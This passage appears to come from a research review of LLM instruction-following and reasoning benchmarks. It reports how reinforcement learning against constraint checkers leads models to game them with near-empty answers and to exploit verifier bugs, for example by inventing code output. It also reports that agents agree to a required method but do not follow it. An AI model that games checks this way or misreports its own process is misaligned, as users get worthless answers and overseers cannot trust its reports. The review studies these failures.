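The second reward recovered about 10 of the 12 points lost on AlpacaEval 2 but erased about 15 of the 19 points gained on IFBench. Some of the IFBench loss may come from shorter training, since the combined run had 1,100 steps and the other experiments typically had 2,000.

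*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter rule that rewards the model only if its answer passes both the constraint checks and a test by an LLM judge. The judge works out what the user wanted and decides whether the answer provides it. "Config" would then earn nothing, if the judge was right. The drawback is that a second model has to read answers throughout training.

### The same pattern in leading models

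In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported that the problem also affects leading models. They gave the models IFBench's requests with and without the constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated how well each answer dealt with the request on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They measured compliance with the constraints using IFBench's own metric, prompt-level loose accuracy.

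Every model in the comparison answered well when given only the request. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that met the most constraints, so models that ranked higher on IFBench tended to answer the requests worse. The judges gave 2.00 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4", quoted earlier. Without the constraint, the model had written a proper explanation, which was rated 9.33. A good explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the model could have met the constraint and still answered well.

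Yoon and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, because models whose developers had used it for instruction following tended to combine high constraint scores with low quality. A pattern across models from different companies can't establish the cause, but the OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison because the Allen Institute released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but answered the requests less well. The training also covered other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

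The researchers' own IF-RLVR runs on Tülu and Qwen3 models isolate the effect better. Averaged over the five set-ups, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality, judged this time only by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in every set-up. IFBench's word constraints showed both the largest gain in constraints met and the largest loss of quality, and the answers there also became much shorter.

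### CALIF: rewarding a plausible answer to the request

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what the checker reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so only the two factors in the numerator matter. The first is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the checkers measure. The second is how likely the answer is as a reply to the request without the constraints. IF-RLVR doesn't reward this second factor, and "config" is a very unlikely reply to a question about what some code does.

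The researchers estimate the second factor with a copy of the model from before the training. They take the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given only the request:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, y_t is one token and y_<t is the text before it. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average was −1.50 before training, which means a typical token probability of e^−1.50, or about 22%. After IF-RLVR, the average was −5.91 and the typical token probability was about 0.3%.

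Simply rewarding a higher likelihood fails in another way. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and a model trained with a direct likelihood bonus learned to write long, repetitive answers. Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF) instead rewards a range. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihoods of these two answers, both measured against the request alone, give a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If r is the share of constraints met, the reward is

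r if ℓ < ℓ₀  
r + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0  
0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

An answer below the range fits the request less well than the model's earlier attempt, so it gets no bonus. An answer above the range is suspiciously predictable and gets nothing at all. (If the first bound turns out to be higher than the second, the model gets r up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.)

A bonus of 0.1 can strongly affect training, even though an empty answer that passes still earns 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers to a prompt pass and four of them get the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.0. The standard deviation is then 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Under plain IF-RLVR, all eight answers would have earned the same reward, so the model would have learned nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains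 why CALIF still worked with a bonus of only 0.001.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part of the reward does:

| Training | Prompts passed | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
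| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The model writes very short answers without the lower bound, much as it does under IF-RLVR, and its answers get longer and worse without the upper bound.

Across all five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of prompts passed to 34.64%, with an average quality of 4.59. It kept about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain on constraints without the loss of quality. Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler remedy with Qwen3-1.7B, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour. A penalty strong enough to keep quality at 3.98 left almost no gain on constraints, with 23.00% of prompts passed.

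CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks that use rubrics, or lists of criteria for judging an answer. IF-RLVR did so in only 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on format, which is closest to what the checkers had rewarded.

An LLM judge can also supply the bonus. In tests with Tülu 3 8B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the judge's bonus generally led to higher quality ratings than CALIF, as expected when training and testing use the same rating prompt. CALIF did better on most other measures, and it needs no judge during training.

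### Biased judges and awkward constraints

The quality ratings are only as reliable as the judges. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests LLM judges on instruction following, found significant deficiencies in current judge models. Yoon and colleagues' rating prompt also covers depth and creativity, so a judge may mark down a brief answer that a user would be happy with.

For the leading models, the researchers reduced this risk by averaging three judges from different companies. For the training runs, they compared CALIF and IF-RLVR answers in pairs and showed GPT-5.6 Sol each pair in both orders. An answer won only if the judge preferred it both times. CALIF won 1,065 of the 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest. Swapping the order deals with position bias, but a judge that favours long answers would favour them in either order.

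IF-RLVR also lowered the likelihood measure, which needs no judge. This is good evidence that the answers fitted the requests less well. The measure is weaker evidence for CALIF, because CALIF trains the model to stay within a range of that same measure. The sample answers are perhaps the most convincing evidence, because a reader can see that "config" does not explain a function.

Another objection is that some constraints rule out a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint. But a constraint can still make a good answer much harder to write. A model that follows it would get a lower quality rating than a model that ignores it, even if each wrote the best answer it could.

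On prompts that a model passed both before and after IF-RLVR, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points. The constraints can't explain this loss, because the model had already met them with better answers before the training. The comparison of leading models with and without constraints can't settle whether the training lowers quality, because the constraints themselves could cause the fall in that comparison.

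On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and 0.28 under CALIF. This comparison is harder to interpret, because CALIF passed fewer new prompts and they may have been easier. Some of the 2.05-point fall could be an unavoidable result of meeting a hard constraint. But quality also fell on prompts that the models had already passed, which shows that IF-RLVR lowers quality even when the constraint doesn't require it.

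### When the checker itself is wrong

In the examples so far, the checkers worked as programmed, but training can also go wrong because a checker makes mistakes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can learn to exploit a checker's errors matters more than how often the checker errs. Models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. In one study they cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%.

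Errors with a pattern can do much more harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time:

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final score |
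| Rejects correct answers in English | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower score |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

The models could work around the wrong rejections. When the checker rejected answers in English, for example, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. The wrong acceptances were worse because they rewarded wrong answers. Once almost every answer earned a reward, the reward did little to improve the models.

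The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. The model trained on "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary, mostly correct working. The model trained on "python" wrote code, then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

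A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. If C(t) is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than average, and training usually stalls without collapsing. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is common from the start, training tends to collapse. A rare trigger with a negative C(t) usually does no harm, because the model stops using it before learning to exploit it.

A checker's error rate before training can be a misleading guide to how well training will go. In one experiment, researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by allowing only errors on one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer mistakes, but training went worse, perhaps because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

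Constraint checks that ignore the request are more like the "python" case than the "Certainly" case. Very short answers are easy to write and usually poor, so rewarding them pushes the model away from good answers.

Commonly used checkers also make systematic errors. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) is the source of the earlier example, in which four mathematics checkers rejected rewritten but correct answers. Most of the wrong rejections had little to do with mathematics. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of them, and even a full stop after a correct expression could lead to a rejection.

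One of the four also accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Xin did not train any models, so the effect of these errors on training is unknown, but the experiments on sums suggest that the rejections would mainly slow learning.

Developers can look for such errors before they start training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) planted common bugs in simple checkers and tested them with automatically generated wrong answers. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of faulty instructions to software tools and 56% of faulty programs. These rates don't show how reliable real checkers are, because the bugs were deliberate and the test answers were designed to exploit them. Some fixes were simple, though. The mathematics checker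 accepted any answer whose first number was correct, and requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 83% to 23%.

Replacing the rules with an LLM judge doesn't remove the problem. In one study cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with the right kind of phrase, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs ended up as just "Thought Process:". The survey found only seven studies that tested defences against such exploitable errors during training. Of the 46 studies in which researchers trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to other model families.

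### LIFT-Bench: constraints on parts of a document

Some researchers have instead redesigned the test so that an empty answer earns less. LIFT-Bench, a document-writing test that Goldstein and colleagues built at AI21 Labs, has 784 tasks. Most come with an outline and attach each constraint to one section. In a task about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the section on history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official event. Programs check the language and count the uses of "tournament", while a language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges whether the section describes the event.

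Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and all other constraints for 90%, including program-checked ones such as word counts. If these make up half of a task's constraints, a document that followed the outline and met all of them but had none of the required content would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Goldstein and colleagues write that such a document would score close to zero, but their formula doesn't support this. Their scoring is still much better than IFBench's, which can give such a document full marks.

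Tying constraints to sections also makes judging easier, since the judge reads only the relevant text. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 cases. Of the 78 answers that people had rejected, the judge accepted 68 when it saw the whole document and 45, still more than half, when it saw only the relevant text.

The constraints can also conflict, because no step of the automatic construction checks whether they are compatible. The hockey task, for instance, requires an English word in a German text.

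Strong models do well when constraints apply to sections of a document. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on these tasks but only 71% when every constraint applied to the whole document. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second overall with 87%, so its five-number reply on IFBench did not come from a general inability to combine content with constraints.

Goldstein and colleagues also made a training set, LIFT-Train, that uses the same scoring as its reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on it and, in a separate run, on IFTrain:

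| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Yoon and colleagues used three rubric-based tests, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. During the IFTrain run, the median answer length fell from 114 words to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The model's entire answer was "China", and it earned the full reward.

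The LIFT-Train run had no such collapse. Its tasks require whole documents, which keeps answers long, but a version with prompts more like IFTrain's also avoided the collapse. However, the model gained almost 40 points on LIFT-Bench and barely more than one on any other test, so most of the improvement may be overfitting to LIFT-Bench's kind of task.

### ComplexIF: program checks and judged rubrics

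The second half of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks, which Xu and colleagues built around instructions that are hard to check with rules, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. Each task has a rubric with a median of six items. Programs check about a fifth of the items and LLM judges check the rest.

Models met only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints in the first half, but 90.6% of the rubric items in the second. No model passed more than 76.5% of the rubric tasks in full, because missing any one item fails the whole task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the program-checked half, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the rubric half.

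The way the researchers chose tasks may partly explain Claude's lead. They kept a rubric task only if Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy every item in at least one of up to eight attempts, which removed the tasks hardest for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and the most lenient one for 12 of the 14 models. Averaging the judges' scores limits the effect of that leniency, and all three judges ranked the models in almost the same order. But a model's score could differ by up to 8.7 points depending on the judge. Pairs of judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64 because most items pass.

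Models that did well on one half of ComplexIF usually did well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the two halves consist of different tasks, so the correlation doesn't show how having to meet a difficult constraint affects the content of the same answer. It is therefore compatible with the finding that models which meet more constraints answer requests worse.

Like IFBench, the program-checked half tests only whether a reply meets the constraints, not whether it answers the prompt. The filter that decided whether a task was solvable had the same limit. A reply such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4" could still pass in this half, because the judges read only the answers to the rubric tasks.

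## Do these scores measure general capability?

Developers cite BBH scores as evidence that a model reasons well, and IFEval scores as evidence that it follows instructions. Going from the score to the ability takes three premises:

- The test questions are a fair sample of the situations that call for the ability.
- A model needs the ability to pass them.
- A model that passes them will also do well on other tasks that call for the ability.

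Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. Two of their standards are convergent validity, which means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, and discriminant validity, which means that scores on tests of different abilities correlate less. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that each correlate as strongly with a geography quiz as with each other. In that case, there is no evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular.

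### What the questions leave out

BBH covers many kinds of reasoning, but Suzgun and colleagues chose its 23 tasks for their difficulty, not at random from all reasoning problems. They sampled at random only within each task. The small standard error of a BBH score, about 0.4 points for a score of 90%, therefore covers only how much the score might change with new questions from the same tasks.

The uncertainty about new tasks is much larger. If a model's 23 task scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15/√23, or about 3 points, even if the tasks were a random sample. Kazemi and colleagues also found that BBH tests some skills poorly or not at all, such as using information from much earlier in a long text and reasoning against one's prior beliefs. So a high BBH score is poor evidence that a model can work through a long contract with unusual terms.

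IFEval is narrower, because a program cannot check much of what people ask for, such as an explanation that a beginner can follow. Its 25 types of constraint don't represent even the checkable ones well, since several models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. Such gaps are common. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.

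### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A model can answer a question correctly without having the ability the question is meant to test, for example by guessing. In the earlier example, where correcting for guessing lowers a score from 65% to 50%, about 23% of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

A model can also pass or fail because of an ability the benchmark isn't meant to test. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) estimated which abilities Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct draws on for several benchmarks. LogiQA, which is supposed to test logic, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes and only modestly on deduction. A strict answer format can also hide good reasoning. On *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025), a test with complicated instructions, the reasoning model QwQ got more final answers right than GPT-4o but followed the required format less well than models with only seven billion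 parameters.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the worked examples in BBH prompts must be logically valid to help. They ran Codex on every task, each with about 200 to 250 questions, using three kinds of prompt. The first asked for the answer directly, the second gave three examples with valid reasoning, and the third gave three examples with invalid reasoning that still ended in the right answer. One invalid example included the claim that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" simplifies to "not True". Another included the inference that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018.

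Valid examples gave the best average score, but invalid ones scored almost as high, and both beat direct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues show the averages only in a chart, without exact figures. They tested only one model and wrote each invalid example once, without tuning it.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports an earlier experiment on easier tasks, in which examples with invalid reasoning lowered the five reported measures by between 0.8 and 9.0 points. On GSM8K, 134 questions were answered correctly only with the valid examples, and 62 only with the invalid ones. Valid reasoning in the examples therefore helped, but it made no difference on most questions.

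A model given bad logic in the prompt may still reason well in its own answer, and the 2022 study found that models mostly did. A model can learn from examples that it should write out steps and finish with an answer, even if it ignores their logic. A gain from worked examples is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to reason from them. To find out whether right answers come with sound reasoning, researchers have to check the model's own steps.

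Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did this with small models trained from scratch on artificial school mathematics. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of manatees per salt marsh and organs per manatee, so a program can check every step. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations and then faced problems with up to 23. This table shows the share of right final answers:

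| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Valid, with 10% shuffling | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

When the model trained on valid steps answered familiar problems correctly, its steps were almost always valid. But on the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and grammar but used the wrong quantities.

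The models in the other two rows never wrote a valid solution. The one trained on steps from unrelated problems still correctly answered most problems with up to seven operations, but beyond its training range it did little better than the score of about 15% it would get by always answering zero. Evidently a small model can solve short problems, but not long ones, without useful written steps.

The checker is strict, since it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to equal the right one. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written solution is invalid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) had already found a weak link between right answers and valid steps, and in some cases reinforcement learning improved the answers while making the steps worse.

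Leading models do better, at least on physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) covers 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step in the reasoning. This count includes false steps that the final answer doesn't depend on, so fewer than 24 answers may rest on a bad argument. The count is also uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

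The 15.6% figure does not apply directly to BBH. The physics questions have no answer options, which makes lucky guesses rarer, but they are also much harder. In both cases, a right answer from a strong model usually comes with sound steps, but checking answers against a key does not reveal the exceptions.

### What 4,395 models show about BBH

If BBH's tasks measure a general ability to reason, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the 19 tasks with complete results. Kearns used rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on two tasks and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

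The average correlation over all pairs of tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between the penguin table and coloured objects tasks, which both require looking up properties in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between sports understanding and web of lies. Guessing may partly explain this low figure. Web of lies has two options, and the leaderboard made models choose without writing out any reasoning steps. If most models scored near 50%, their ranking on this task would be mostly luck.

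Larger models tend to do better on everything, so Kearns next removed the effect of size. For each task, Kearns used a curve to predict the score from the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. Among models of the same size, those that do well on one task therefore still tend to do well on others. This is good evidence that scores on different tasks have something in common besides the effect of parameter count.

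That shared quality could be something other than reasoning, such as better training data, more computing power during training, or familiarity with multiple-choice questions, since every task on the leaderboard used that format.

Kearns also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Parameter count explained about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for model size and that the general ability it seems to represent is an illusion.

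The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns's preferred analysis makes two changes. It includes model size as a variable, and it replaces each raw score p with

x = log[(p − c) / (1 − p)]

where c is the chance baseline. (Kearns also allows for each task's difficulty.) This stretches differences near the top of the scale. With a baseline of 50%, a rise from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as one from 70% to 75%. The large factor then breaks up, but it does so even when size is left out:

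| Analysis | Largest factor | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 72% | 16% | – |
| Transformed scores | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Transformed scores and model size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

So the change seems to come from the new scale rather than from including size. Whether BBH measures mainly one thing or several depends on how an analyst treats the difference between 90% and 95%.

Kearns interprets the three factors as different abilities. The largest is strongest on simple counting and lookup tasks. The second combines logical deduction with sarcasm and funny misspellings, which is hard to describe as a single skill. The third is strongest on tasks that require tracking several changes, such as the shuffled objects task. Kearns chose these descriptions after seeing the results, so they need testing on other data.

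A better test of an ability estimate is whether it predicts something new. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 and predicted its score on the missing task. The weaker 80% of results served to fit the prediction and the top 20% to test it:

| Basis for the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's ability estimates | 1.156 |
| An older method, based on principal components | 1.473 |
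| Number of parameters only | 3.561 |

Kearns's method had a smaller error than the older one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The evidence for an improvement was even weaker on the data used for fitting (p = 0.776). About 70% of the improvement came from a single task, temporal sequences. These results give little reason to prefer the abilities from Kearns's method to the older method's components.

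The comparison with parameter count matters more for judging whether performance carries over to other tasks. Kearns's estimates were better predictors than parameter count on all 19 tasks, so scores on some BBH tasks are informative about others, even among models of the same size. But all the predictions are within one benchmark and one answer format, so they don't show that BBH predicts success at real work.

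### A general factor across benchmarks

Other researchers have found a similar pattern across different benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its statistical model, using a single general factor, ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time in data not used to fit it. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%.

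If there is a general factor, so that nearly all benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, BBH gives a quick estimate of how a new model compares with others. But it is then hard to argue that BBH measures reasoning in particular, because a test of knowledge would rank the models in much the same way.

The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard are modified copies or merges of a few original models. Scores from such closely related models are not independent observations. Information about who submitted a model explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did.

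A correlation across models also doesn't mean that raising one score will raise another. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained two models on the whole of a dataset and on 10% of it, chosen in several ways. With the examples that one older method picked for their difficulty, the scores changed as follows:

| Model and dataset | GSM8K, all data → 10% | BBH, all data → 10% |
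|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.46 → 53.42 | 40.90 → 35.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | 55.42 → 50.64 | 42.20 → 40.67 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 18.73 → 26.80 | 31.18 → 33.68 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 32.37 → 28.89 | 31.84 → 36.55 |

GSM8K and BBH are both meant to test multi-step reasoning, yet in two of the four cases one score rose while the other fell. Four comparisons are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who tracked only GSM8K would have missed a fall of more than five points on BBH.

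### IFEval gains that did not spread

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the effect of constraint training on other benchmarks directly. Their results cover three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B. The earliest had learned from example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The next had also had DPO, and the last had IF-RLVR as well:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
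| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 76.2 | 65.9 | 69.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| After DPO and IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Constraint training raised the IFEval score by 11.1 points, while the MMLU score fell by 2.3 and the BBH score rose by 0.2. The BBH change is well within sampling error. The MMLU drop is small but probably larger than sampling error, if Pyatkin and colleagues used all 14,042 MMLU questions. They describe performance on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH as comparable before and after training.

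The DPO stage raised IFEval by 8.3 points and GSM8K by almost as much. Constraint training then raised IFEval by even more, but nothing else in the table improved. So an IFEval gain may or may not indicate general improvement, depending on how the developer achieved it.

A more extreme case is the Qwen2.5 7B base model, which received constraint training without first being trained as an assistant. It then scored 87.8 on IFEval but 15.3 on GSM8K and 26.0 on BBH (about the chance baseline). The original model may have been much more capable than these scores suggest, since models not trained as assistants often answer in the wrong form. Still, after constraint training it scored higher on IFEval than the DPO version of Tülu, which scored 68.7 on BBH.

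MMLU is an imperfect measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open models and concluded that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. Choosing the top 50 models by total score would leave out about 22% of the 50 that are best at science and mathematics. Constraint training gives a model no new facts, so there is little reason to expect it to raise MMLU scores. The flat BBH score is better evidence that reasoning did not improve.

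None of this counts against IFEval as a test of a specific skill. If following constraints is a separate ability, discriminant validity requires that IFEval scores can rise without MMLU or BBH scores rising. IFEval has more trouble with convergent validity, which requires agreement with other tests of the same skill. IF-RLVR raised scores on IFBench, but scores on two broader tests of instruction following fell slightly in Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain run.

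The ability to follow these constraints may also not carry over from a model's final answer to the reasoning before it. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one constraint, such as no commas, only capital letters or a word limit. The constraint applied to the final answer in one version and to the reasoning in another. The models met 57.3% of the constraints in their answers but only 15.6% in their reasoning. Even the best model, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, fell from 78.7% to 25.0%.

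The models could adapt some features of their reasoning but not others. None wrote its reasoning in capitals or in JSON, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the required language. Further training on suitable examples raised one model's score from 11% to 27%, which suggests that the low scores are partly due to a lack of such training. These were open models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

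### Instructions about how to do a task

IFEval does not include instructions about how to carry out a task. For example, an auditor might tell an AI agent to open 50 files one at a time, without using a tool that reads them all at once. IFEval's checkers could not test this, because the agent's final report may look the same whether or not it obeyed.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested such instructions with logs of the agent's actions. The main measure is

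compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees to the method − share in which it follows it

In ten sessions with the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed every time and never complied, so its gap was 100 points. The other five models also read no files in the required way with this prompt. Compliance changed a great deal with the wording:

| Model | Ban on batch reading | Urgent deadline | "As a senior auditor" |
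|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

The failures with the default prompt may mainly reflect how models work when the request leaves the method open, since Shin describes the prompt's wording only as "check these files". The explicit ban on batch reading is a fairer test, and the average there is about 66%. Mentioning a deadline worked better, averaging 75%, even though a deadline is a reason to hurry. The results evidently depend on more than how clearly the prompt states the method.

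Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision, as instructed, in 97% of sessions, but followed the instruction to mask personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards what a model writes but not what it does. This is plausible, since written reasons are part of the visible answer, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

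Models could often follow the method when the set-up changed. One correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 cases Shin tested, and removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to about 75%. So a low compliance rate doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the ability.

Shin also argues that no judge can reliably detect the gap from text alone, because a judge who sees only the reports must give the same verdict to two sessions with identical reports, even if only one followed the method. Text can still contain clues. Language models that judged only the text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. Nine human raters did worse, and by majority vote they failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied.

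IFEval scores only the final text, so a high score is no evidence that an agent will follow a required procedure. This limit isn't inherent to rule-based scoring, because a program can check the procedure as easily as it counts words if it has a log of the agent's actions.

### The case for narrow tests

A test can support a narrow claim even if it doesn't support a broader one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, and see a problem only when people treat the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

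The same distinction applies to IFEval. A score of 95% supports the claim that a model usually meets simple formal constraints in short pieces of writing. That is useful to a company whose software needs valid JSON or whose website has a 200-word limit, even if the model is bad at physics. The company would still want to test its own prompts, because models often fail slight variants of prompts they have passed, and to read some answers, because an empty answer can satisfy the constraints. A narrow claim about BBH would name the tasks a model can do, such as following a series of swaps or working out an order from clues.

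Failing an easy question can be more informative than passing it. Suppose a reliable model meets a simple constraint 98% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time. The reliable model is only 1.4 times as likely to pass (0.98/0.70), so a pass does little to distinguish them, but the unreliable model is 15 times as likely to fail (0.30/0.02).

This advantage depends on an accurate checker. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the answers that meet the constraint, the reliable model will fail the check 6.9% of the time and the unreliable one 33.5%. The unreliable model is then only about five times as likely to fail. A developer can recover much of the lost information by reading the failed answers, of which there are only 27 at a prompt-level IFEval score of 95%.
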